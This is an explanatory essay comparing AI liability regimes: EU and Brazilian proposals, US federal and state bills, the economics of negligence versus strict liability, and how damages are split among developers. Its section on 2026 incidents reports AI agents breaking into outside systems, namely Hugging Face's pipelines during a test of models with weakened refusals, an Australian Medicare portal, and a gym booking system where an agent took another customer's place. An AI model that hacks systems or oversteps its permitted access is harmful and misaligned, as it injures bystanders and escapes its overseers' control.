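The European Parliament proposed a two-level liability regime in October 2020. It cannot introduce legislation itself, so it adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to do so and attached a draft regulation. Operators of high-risk AI systems, which would be listed in an annex, would be strictly liable. Operators of all other systems would be presumed at fault, but could escape liability by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it updated.

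The draft's definition of "operator" covered both the business that runs a system, such as a hospital, and any company that continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet could easily be an operator, while one that released the weights and had no further involvement probably would not be.

The draft capped strict liability at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that led to a provable economic loss. Each cap covered everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If their combined claims exceeded the cap, each would receive proportionally less, so the families of 100 people killed in one accident would get at most €20,000 each. Claims under product liability law remained available and could be worth more.

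The caps made the risk easier to insure, and the draft required operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance. The caps also meant that strict liability worked best for small accidents and hardly at all for disasters, the reverse of the ARCH Act's approach. The $20 million precaution against a $50 billion disaster would cost a developer several times the most it could owe under the caps for a single accident.

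The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would still have required victims to prove fault and did not take up strict liability. A system's risk affected only how victims could prove their case. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and if a company refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Once the victim had shown fault, the court could also presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of causation applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

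Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the Commission's approach half-hearted in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023) because it relied so much on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He proposed strict liability for the most dangerous systems and rules that would make it easier for victims of other systems to prove their claims. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

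The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. A revised product liability directive takes effect in December 2026. The directive will make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). It applies to ordinary software as well as frontier models and has no risk tiers.

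Brazil's bill 2338/2023 originally resembled the European Parliament's draft without the caps. It would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable in proportion to their part in the harm, and courts would have presumed fault for other systems. The Senate removed this rule from the version it passed in December 2024, which leaves liability to the existing civil and consumer codes but requires courts to consider a system's autonomy and degree of risk when deciding which regime applies. Judges could still grade liability by risk, but developers would find it harder to predict their liability before release.

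### Bills without tiers in the US Congress

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability too, but mostly under existing laws. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing laws would work better than new rules. The legal experts she cites doubt that those laws are strong enough. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*), and it is hard to prove that a company intended what its agent did on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and nobody would be liable.

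Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend strict liability to AI if they see it as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. If Calo is right, strict liability for frontier developers will have to come from legislation.

US Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the most detailed federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, in 2025. It applies to any AI system and defines the term so broadly that a weather app could qualify. A victim can win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. The bill also makes developers strictly liable for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when they sold or distributed it.

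Several clauses would make AI cases easier for plaintiffs to win. A system's design includes any unexpected skills or behaviors, so a developer would struggle to argue that it didn't design the behavior that caused the harm. A court can infer a design defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Harm includes financial and reputational injury as well as injury to people and damage to property.

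The bill can hold developers of dangerous systems to a higher standard without sorting systems into tiers. To prove a design defect, a victim normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a developer should foresee more risks from an agent that can hack than from a weather app. But courts do this grading case by case. If nobody knows of a safer design, someone harmed by a frontier model usually has no design-defect claim unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is meant for such cases.

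Representative Lori Trahan's proposal is closer to that kind of strict liability. The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, was still a discussion draft when Trahan announced it on October 7, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm from their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Liability would depend on whether an agent caused harm, not on the model's risk tier.

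Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that, before the bill was introduced, Hawley said it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc says the version they introduced covers developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. The difference matters to victims because recklessness is much harder to prove. The bill also has criminal provisions.

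At the Senate hearing where Hawley promoted the bill, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law could adapt to AI but urged Congress to impose strict liability on developers. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would stay closer to existing law. It would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

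### Fines in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on frontier AI, grade developers by size but give accident victims no new right to damages. They let the state seek civil penalties from developers that break rules such as the duty to report safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027.

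The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists this rule under the heading "Strict Liability", though it differs from strict liability in tort law. A regulator would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, which is close to asking whether the developer was careful, and a developer could have broken the rule without hurting anyone.

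### The 2026 agent incidents

Several break-ins to outside systems by AI agents in 2026 show how the rules might work for real victims. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the data pipelines of Hugging Face, another AI company (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). The models were taking part in an internal cybersecurity test, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. One had not yet been released, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their capabilities.

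Two other cases come from Australia. An OpenAI agent breached a government Medicare portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. In the second case, Axios reports, a user wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. The user's agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservation software and took another customer's place.

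Even if the ARCH Act had been in force where the harms happened, it would not have made anyone strictly liable for the Hugging Face attack or the lost place in the class, because both fell far below its threshold. Its critical infrastructure clause might conceivably cover a health portal, but only if the disruption was significant.

Rhode Island's bill sets no minimum amount of harm, and OpenAI's frontier models would probably meet its compute and cost tests. Breaking into a computer system is a crime when a human does it, so Hugging Face could also satisfy the rule about conduct. The condition about users is harder to meet, because OpenAI was itself using the models, with their refusals weakened, and could perhaps have anticipated that they would attack a real target. If so, the bill's strict liability would not apply. Hugging Face could then sue for ordinary negligence, but it would have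 to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The same foreseeability would help it do so.

The type of loss might be a bigger obstacle. H 5224 requires harm that would count in a negligence case, and American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses in such cases. The cost of investigating a breach may therefore not count unless the agent also damaged data or equipment, and a missed fitness class almost certainly wouldn't count.

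The AI LEAD Act avoids that problem by including financial injury, but it has others. Its strict liability depends on a defect at the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI had not sold the unreleased model to anyone. The Act's test for defective design refers to the same moment. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face could sue. The Act defines a claimant as any person, including companies and governments, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The person who lost a place in the fitness class would fit the Act better than Hugging Face.

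The table gives the likely result under each rule.

| Rule | Would a victim have a claim? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Almost certainly not | Far too little harm |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Only the state can collect penalties |
| Rhode Island's H 5224 | Possibly | Purely financial loss; a developer that is also the user may have been able to anticipate the conduct |
| European Parliament's 2020 draft | Possibly | Unless the system is on the high-risk list, the operator can escape by proving its diligence |
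| AI LEAD Act | Possibly, for an individual | Proof of a defect; companies and governments may be unable to sue |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Probably, if the limits on hacking were unreasonable | Proof of what the developer failed to do |
| CLAIM Act draft | Probably | Which losses the final text covers |

Negligence law might also work better than the table's stricter rules. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court doesn't always need to look inside an AI system to find fault, just as it could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light. Hugging Face could similarly argue that a company that deliberately weakens a model's refusals to hack should make sure the model can't reach anyone else's systems. OpenAI could reply that the industry has few settled standards for such tests.

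These victims could still have sued OpenAI under a compute threshold, but a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage would have kept them all from claiming under strict liability. The harm in these cases was mostly slight, and legislators may prefer to leave small claims to ordinary law. The Hugging Face attack also shows that a liability rule that begins when a product is sold will not cover accidents during testing, when developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards.

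## What strict liability changes compared with negligence

Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. That covers most of the danger of driving, because careful drivers rarely hurt anyone, but blasting stays dangerous even when the crew does everything right. Legislators who apply negligence to weaker AI models and strict liability to the top tier assume that frontier models are more like blasting. Their case depends on how much risk a model still poses after its developer has taken every reasonable precaution.

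### Care and activity

Suppose the developer facing a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of $50 billion in harm could pay the whole sum. The harm averages $50 million a year, and the precaution, which costs $20 million a year, prevents half of it. American judges often test for reasonable care by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. If so, the defendant should have taken it. Judge Learned Hand set out this test in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under it, the developer should take the precaution, because $20 million is less than the $25 million in harm prevented.

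| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly harm | $50 million | $25 million |
| Developer's yearly cost under negligence | $50 million in damages | $20 million for the precaution |
| Developer's yearly cost under strict liability | $50 million in damages | $45 million: $20 million for the precaution and $25 million in damages |

The developer saves money by taking the precaution under either rule. It saves more under negligence ($30 million, against $5 million under strict liability) because a careful developer owes no damages. So if courts judge care accurately, strict liability won't give developers a stronger incentive to take well-known precautions.

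The two rules can lead a developer to different decisions about whether to release a model. Under negligence, the developer gains from releasing any model worth more than $20 million a year to it, while under strict liability the threshold is $45 million. A model worth $30 million would earn the developer $10 million under negligence but lose it $15 million under strict liability, so a strictly liable developer would not release it. If nobody else benefits from the model, that is the right decision, because the release would cost society $45 million a year and bring in $30 million.

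Economists call the first effect care and the second the level of activity. Activity includes how many models a company releases, how many customers it serves and how long it keeps an old model online. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care can ignore the remaining harm when it makes these choices, because the victims bear it.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which uses the same test of the model's conduct as H 5224, but he makes a broader argument in his essays. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) starts from the fact that frontier developers put other people at risk without having to pay for it. A government can tax carbon emissions because it can estimate the damage from each ton. Nobody can put a price on an AI company's decisions in advance, but Weil expects AI accidents to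 be easier to trace to a particular system than climate damage is to a particular emitter. He therefore prefers to make companies pay for harm after it happens.

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, doubts that negligence can do this, because courts ask narrow questions about care. If an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way. They would ask whether a company had used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a system when so little is known about controlling one. In the earlier numerical example, a court would check only whether the company had taken the $20 million precaution. It would not consider whether a model worth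 $30 million justified the $25 million of harm that remained.

Strict liability also rewards developers for finding new ways to make models safe. Suppose a research team could develop a technique that costs $10 million a year to use and cuts the remaining annual harm from $25 million to $12.5 million. A strictly liable developer would save $2.5 million a year by using it, before the cost of the research. Under negligence, a developer that follows established practice would save nothing, because it already owes nothing. It might even lose money, since courts could start to expect the technique once it was known to work. Weil considers this an important advantage of strict liability because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe.

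Weil thinks bystanders are the people who most need legal protection. A user who has a bad experience with a model can switch to a competitor, but an agent could empty the bank account of someone who has never dealt with the developer. Weil also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, since they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. They would still have to decide what caused the harm.

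Weil also argues that liability works even when people disagree about the risks, because it "scales automatically with risk". Damages do scale with risk, but a developer has to decide on precautions before it knows what the damages will be. If it wrongly believes that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, it will expect the precaution to prevent only $2.5 million of harm a year and will refuse to pay $20 million for it under either strict liability or negligence. Weil would therefore require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that the insurer, as a more cautious company, has its own money at stake.

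Renee Henson also argues for strict liability in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024). She points out that AI developers admit they don't know what their technology can do, for good or bad, and concludes that the law on abnormally dangerous activities suits it well.

### Can a court find the release itself careless?

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and disputes Weil's account of what courts do. He also co-wrote the Lawfare article that gave tort law a secondary role beside regulation. Weil's 2024 essay was a reply to that article. Ramakrishnan agrees that hardly any judge would let a jury decide whether a truck driver should have avoided a longer, prettier route. But he thinks this is because social norms allow people to drive for pleasure, and that no such norm allows a company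 to release a model that might do serious harm in ways it can't predict.

Courts have sometimes treated an activity as careless in itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. But the cricket club won that case because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground. A developer could similarly argue that a 1-in-2,000 chance of disaster is too small to make it careless, though $50 billion of harm is far greater than one person's injury.

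Weil argues in a draft from July 2026 that some AI failures come from behavior that science can't yet predict or prevent, so a court couldn't identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer would be foolish to use this defense, because it would be admitting that it had released a dangerous model it couldn't control, and a jury might add punitive damages. He found no AI case in which a developer had tried it. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, for instance, OpenAI's defense is that it tested the model thoroughly. But the absence of such cases is weak evidence about the worst accidents, since suits over chatbot conversations concern risks for which developers already have safeguards.

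If Ramakrishnan is right about courts, negligence could prevent the same bad releases as strict liability. A court would weigh the model's $30 million value against its $45 million cost in precautions and remaining harm, decide that releasing it was unreasonable, and make the developer pay. The developer would expect this and not release the model. If the model also brought other people $40 million a year in benefits, the court could count those and find the release reasonable. Negligence would then work better than strict liability, which ignores such benefits.

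Under negligence, the court would have to estimate both the benefits of a general-purpose model and the chance of a disaster that may never have happened before. Under strict liability, the developer makes those estimates, and the court only has to establish who caused the damage and how large it was. Much of the disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan is about how well judges and juries would handle the harder task of making the estimates themselves, and there are too few AI cases to tell.

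The line between care and activity is also blurred. Suppose the developer could offer the model only to vetted customers, which would cut its value to the developer from $30 million to $24 million a year and the remaining harm from $25 million to $2 million. A court applying negligence could call this a precaution and expect it, since it costs $6 million and prevents $23 million of harm. Or it could treat the choice of customers as a business decision and not review it. Under strict liability, the label doesn't matter, because the developer would make $2 million a year from the restricted release and lose $15 million from the full one, so it would restrict access without a court requiring it.

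### Two repairs to negligence law

Ramakrishnan accepts that existing negligence law would fail many victims of AI. One reason is the rule against recovering purely financial losses, which could also defeat a claim by Hugging Face. He illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader's parrot that escapes and says clever things about the market. Somebody who loses money by following the parrot's advice can't sue the trader. Under current doctrine, a stranger defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent can't sue the developer either.

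Ramakrishnan would have courts recognize a wider duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did them. New York's highest court took a step in this direction in 2023, when it let victims of an investment banker's fraud sue the bank for negligent supervision even though their loss was purely financial. Ramakrishnan thinks the case against an AI developer is stronger, because the developer made the agent rather than merely hiring it. He also discusses an agent that keeps entering someone's database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend money on investigation and protection. Courts could help that owner by borrowing from federal hacking law.

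Ramakrishnan's duty uses the same comparison with human conduct as H 5224, but it also requires the victim to show that the developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan's second reform would make carelessness easier to prove by bringing the malfunction doctrine from product liability into negligence. Under that doctrine, if the steering of a new car locks on a straight road, many states let the driver's case go to a jury without evidence of the specific defect. An AI model would malfunction if it did something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. A jury could then infer that the developer had been careless, without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care.

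Under strict liability, victims would need fewer expert witnesses, who may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

Ramakrishnan's stronger version resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2024 presumption of negligence, which depended on a model's compute. His depends on the model's behavior instead, so it would need no tiers and could help someone injured by a small model.

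Neither reform would necessarily help the families of the 60 patients killed by the online clinic's dosing error. If the dose was plainly absurd, the families could take their case to a jury without proving what went wrong inside the company. But the developer could still argue that no reasonable test would have caught the error, and a jury that agreed should find for the developer. If the dose had looked plausible, the families might not be able to show a malfunction. In the $50 billion example, the reforms would hold careless developers liable more often, but victims of a careful developer would still bear an average of $25 million in harm a year.

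Ramakrishnan sees another advantage in negligence because it makes plaintiffs investigate what a company did. He cites evidence that companies fear the reputational damage from lawsuits more than the financial loss. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, so they have less reason to look for it. However, he also points out that plaintiffs suing OpenAI have alleged that it squeezed months of safety testing into a week, and that evidence of bad conduct can win them larger awards. Plaintiffs would have the same reason to look for it under strict liability.

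### Paying for the harm without collecting the benefits

So far, the example has counted only one benefit, the $30 million that the model earned its developer. If other people gain more than $15 million a year that the developer can't charge them for, society is better off with the model, but a strictly liable developer still won't release it. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, especially for general-purpose models, which can be useful in as many unexpected ways as computers or the internet.

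Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, thinks instead that developers and their customers get most of the benefits, while bystanders bear most of the risk. But a customer's gain affects the developer's decision only if the customer pays for it. A company that gives away a model's weights may earn very little from the model, yet strict liability could make the company pay for all the harm the model causes.

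Weil's main reply is that governments should reward benefits to other people directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Shavell makes the same argument about strict liability in general. If the model brought other people $40 million a year, a $20 million subsidy would leave a strictly liable developer with a profit of $5 million. Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies. He thinks excusing developers from paying for harm amounts to another subsidy, and a badly targeted one, because it gives the most help to the companies that create the most risk.

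Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change which questions a model answers. Suppose answering questions about painkiller doses earns a developer $1 million a year, saves users $10 million in unnecessary trips to the doctor, and leads to $2 million of harm when people misuse the answers. Society gains $9 million, but a strictly liable developer loses $1 million and will train the model to refuse. A $50 million grant for releasing the model makes no difference, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for those answers would work, and Ramakrishnan doubts any agency could run such subsidies for every useful thing a model does. Under negligence, the developer should owe nothing if it was reasonable to let the model answer.

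This is a good argument against making developers strictly liable for everything their models do. It is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because bad advice about painkillers will rarely cause one. Weil also points out that developers can often make a system safer without making it much less useful, in which case strict liability gives them a reason to make it safer rather than withdraw it.

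### Has America tried this before?

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) that the United States has already tried to make industry safer through strict liability and failed. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars expanded manufacturers' liability in the hope that companies would compete on safety. Ball blames the wider expansion of liability for vaccine makers leaving the American market, for malpractice insurance premiums that rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and for towns that removed diving boards because they couldn't get insurance. He compares the result to a casino in which a few plaintiffs win large sums and most victims get nothing. He suggests relying on negligence and its milder standard of reasonable care.

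Several of these examples don't support that suggestion. Patients who sue for malpractice normally have to prove negligence, and so do most people who sue a town over an accident at its swimming pool. If these suits drove up insurance costs, they did so under a negligence rule. Vaccines are a better example of the problem with strict liability. Vaccination also protects people who haven't been vaccinated, and a manufacturer can't charge them for that benefit. Ramakrishnan cites research that found more vaccine development and a healthier market after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability.

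In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), Ball proposes that AI developers and their business customers agree by contract who pays for which harms. AI systems could negotiate the terms, and developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. One reader objected that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the developer and its customer would decide how much, unless legislators set a minimum. Ball doesn't offer the idea as an answer to catastrophic risk, and he doubts that liability alone does much to make managers prepare for it.

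### Doubts among people who fear catastrophe

Some members of the AI safety community also oppose strict liability. They think it is unfair to make a developer pay when it has done everything it could and nobody can guarantee how a model will behave. But if the developer doesn't pay, the loss usually falls on a bystander who had no say in the release. The lack of a guarantee may also be a reason to delay releasing the model.

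Critics also say that courts have learned to judge chainsaw designs and complex medical evidence, so they could set demanding duties for AI developers too, and make developers prove they had met them. This would probably work for known precautions, but it would do less to encourage research into unknown ones or to make a developer reconsider a release that no court would question. Someone with a small claim, such as a broken leg and $50,000 in losses, may also be unable to afford to litigate how a company trained its model, even if the company has the burden of proof.

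Others object to the comparison with dynamite because people had seen dynamite kill before judges made blasters strictly liable, whereas experts still disagree about catastrophic AI risk. But the Restatement's test is about foreseeable risk, so a court need not wait for a disaster. The 2026 break-ins showed that models can attack real companies during a test, which made one kind of risk easier to foresee, but they did too little damage to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

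The critics' political argument has held up better. They expected governments competing for AI companies to avoid strict liability, and the proposals for it in Europe, Brazil and Rhode Island have all failed so far. Representative Trahan's draft suggests there is still some interest in Congress.

### What this means for tiers

The argument about activity applies in principle to every model, but strict liability makes little difference when little risk remains after reasonable care. If the remaining harm from a weather model averages $50,000 a year, strict liability will change the decision to release it only if the model is barely profitable. In the frontier example, the remaining harm is $25 million a year, which could change the decision for many models. A legislature that accepted this argument would assign models to tiers by the risk that remains after reasonable care. Training compute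 is a poor measure of that risk, because a very large model with well-understood safeguards might be safer than a small one without them.

Weil's arguments about safety research and how narrowly courts assess negligence also favor strict liability for the top tier, but only while nobody knows how to make the most capable models safe. Once good methods exist, courts can ask whether a developer used them. A model might then move down to a negligence tier without losing capabilities.

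Other arguments have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Bystanders have no contract with the developer of a weak model either, and its inner workings may be just as hard for them to investigate. If these are good reasons to help victims, they apply at every tier. H 5224's rule for people who aren't users would help more of them without its compute threshold, as would Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

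The objection about uncaptured benefits counts against strict liability at every tier, and possibly most at the top, where the models are the most general. One way to limit the problem is to apply strict liability only to harm from particular dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan agrees that designing new pathogens could be abnormally dangerous in a way that sending emails efficiently is not, but he doubts that anyone could draw the line clearly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in complex code, which is more dangerous than one that finds flaws in simple code, and there is no obvious cutoff. He would instead use negligence, which requires more care as the danger rises.

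Legislators who write tiers have to draw lines like these anyway, so the problem is not specific to liability. Ramakrishnan's other objection is harder to answer. It may be worth releasing a model that is good at hacking if it helps defenders repair their systems more than it helps attackers, and strict liability would discourage that release. It is harder to think of a similar public benefit from letting everyone design pathogens. Strict liability therefore makes most sense for capabilities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care and bring few benefits to outsiders. The same frontier model could then fall under strict liability if it helped someone build a biological weapon and under negligence if it gave bad advice about painkillers.

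## Dividing the damages among several developers

Several companies may contribute to the AI system that causes an accident. One trains a base model, a general-purpose model that others build on. Another fine-tunes it for a particular job or distills it into a smaller model. A cloud company hosts the result, a software company builds it into a product, and a customer uses it. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told the US Senate on behalf of LawAI that victims will rarely know which of them was responsible. Arnold expected victims to sue the companies closest to the accident first, although these are often small and have little power to prevent the harm.

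### What the victims collect

Suppose two developers are equally responsible for $50 billion of harm. One owns $30 billion and the other $10 billion.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Richer developer pays | $25 billion | $30 billion |
| Poorer developer pays | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Victims collect | $35 billion | $40 billion |
| Loss left with the victims | $15 billion | $10 billion |

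The richer developer has $5 billion left after paying its half of the damages. It keeps that money under several liability, but the victims collect it under joint and several liability. The richer developer's right of contribution is then worthless, because the poorer developer has nothing left. Even so, $10 billion of the damages goes unpaid, because the two companies together own only $40 billion.

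Contribution works when both companies can pay. If the harm were $20 billion, the victims could collect all of it from the richer developer, which could then recover $10 billion from the poorer one. Each would end up paying half, as under several liability, but the victims would need to collect from only one company.

Joint and several liability also helps victims who might lose against one of the defendants. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) gives the example of a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the plaintiff recovers $50 on average. Under joint and several liability, the average rises to $75 if the two outcomes are independent, because beating either defendant is enough to collect the full $100. It stays at $50 if the plaintiff will either beat both or lose to both.

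In a negligence case, a court would judge each AI company's care separately, so the outcomes could be fairly independent. Under strict liability, the main dispute may be whether the model caused the harm, and the answer would affect every defendant. Joint and several liability would then add less to victims' expected compensation, but it might make settlements easier. Kornhauser and Revesz found that, when litigation costs are low, the rule discourages settlement if the outcomes are independent and encourages it if they are correlated.

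The rule can make a company with a small part in the harm pay more than its share of the damages. If the defendants in the $100 case were 25% and 75% responsible and the outcomes were independent, the 25% defendant would pay $31.25 on average, about 42% of what the plaintiff collects on average.

### Whether developers take more care

In the earlier example, a $20 million precaution would halve a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of $50 billion in harm. Suppose two strictly liable developers are equally responsible, both can pay, and only one can take the precaution. It would prevent an average of $25 million of harm a year but save that developer only $12.5 million, because the other would have paid the rest. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would refuse. Joint and several liability wouldn't change this, because a developer that paid all the damages could recover half from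 the other through contribution. The two developers could solve the problem by agreeing to pay $10 million each for the precaution.

If the other developer has no money, the precaution still saves the solvent developer only $12.5 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the solvent developer would owe the full $50 billion, so the precaution saves it $25 million and is worth buying.

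This works only if the solvent developer can pay. Suppose the developer with $30 billion could reduce the harm from $50 billion to $46 billion by installing a faster shutdown system. Under several liability, its share would fall from $25 billion to $23 billion. Under joint and several liability, it would lose all $30 billion either way, so the system would save it nothing. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a domino effect, in which one company's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. They conclude that neither rule always deters better.

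When the companies are solvent, joint and several liability makes a bigger difference under negligence than under strict liability. If a careless and a careful developer contribute equally to an accident, and the court divides the harm by causal contribution, the careless one pays for only half the harm under several liability but for all of it under joint and several liability. This is a reason to apply joint and several liability at the negligence tiers too, as the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2024, rather than only alongside strict liability, as Aguirre does.

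American states have tried both rules for ordinary accidents. Many limited joint and several liability from the mid-1980s onward, usually to protect defendants who had played only a small part. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found lower accidental death rates after these reforms, which suggests that people took more care once the rule was weaker. One possible explanation is that plaintiffs who can collect everything from a rich defendant have little reason to pursue a poor one, who then has less incentive to be careful.

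*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) found no clear fall in accidental deaths after states limited joint and several liability. It compared states' death rates from non-traffic accidents between 1981 and 2000, adjusting for income, age, alcohol consumption, other tort reforms and several more factors. After a state limited this liability, its death rate was about 2% higher than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. Including traffic deaths raised the increase to 2.7%, which was statistically significant. Allowing each state its own trend changed the estimate to a statistically insignificant fall of about 1%. Another method, which allowed for the possibility that death rates influence reform, gave a fall of about a third, which is too large to be believable.

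Medical evidence is closer to Carvell and colleagues' result. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes Iizuka's study of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which found fewer preventable complications after states limited the rule.

We can't infer much about AI catastrophes from this evidence, because falls, poisonings and medical errors happen often enough for researchers to compare states, while a $50 billion accident might never happen during a study. But the possible explanation for Carvell and colleagues' result may still apply to AI. A startup that adapts a large company's model might be less careful if it expects victims to sue the large company.

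### The chain in the ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, which makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes, imposes joint and several liability on the frontier developers in a model's "chain of development". The chain includes the developer of the base model, even if another company later fine-tuned or distilled it, as well as developers that materially improved the model's capabilities or released the weights used in the harmful deployment. The Act excludes a developer whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could consider it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

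Everyone else is exempt from the act. The Institute's second model bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, also covers distributors and deployers if the model was defective and their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm.

| Who | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Liable | Liable, unless someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm |
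| Large developer that fine-tunes it | Liable | Liable |
| Startup that fine-tunes it without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a training run | Exempt | Liable |
| Cloud company that hosts it | Exempt, unless it helped shape the model | Probably liable as a distributor |
| Company that builds it into a product | Exempt | Liable as a deployer |
| Customer who uses it | Exempt | Possibly liable as a deployer |

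The ARCH Act has so many exemptions that its chain may often contain only one company. Joint and several liability changes nothing in that case, but it matters when one large developer builds on another's model. Passive investors don't count as developers, but a parent company does if it has day-to-day authority over developing or releasing models, so it can't escape liability just by putting the models in a subsidiary with no money.

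The developers would divide the damages according to how much each contributed to the harm. Courts would consider how far each developer's work on the model's capabilities was a proximate cause of the harm, how much each contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close each one's actions were to the harm in time and function. These factors do not include how careful each developer was, so a careful and a careless developer who contributed equally to the harm would presumably pay equally. A legislature could add care as a factor without requiring victims to prove anything more.

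The ARCH Act also prevents developers from using contracts to pass their liability to customers. Suppose a developer will sell a hospital access to a frontier model only if the hospital agrees to indemnify it, that is, to cover any damages the developer has to pay. The act would void that promise whether the hospital made it before or after an accident. Arnold recommended limits on such clauses because a few powerful developers can demand them from customers who badly want the technology. Developers could still promise to cover their customers' liability, and they could still raise prices to pay for the risk.

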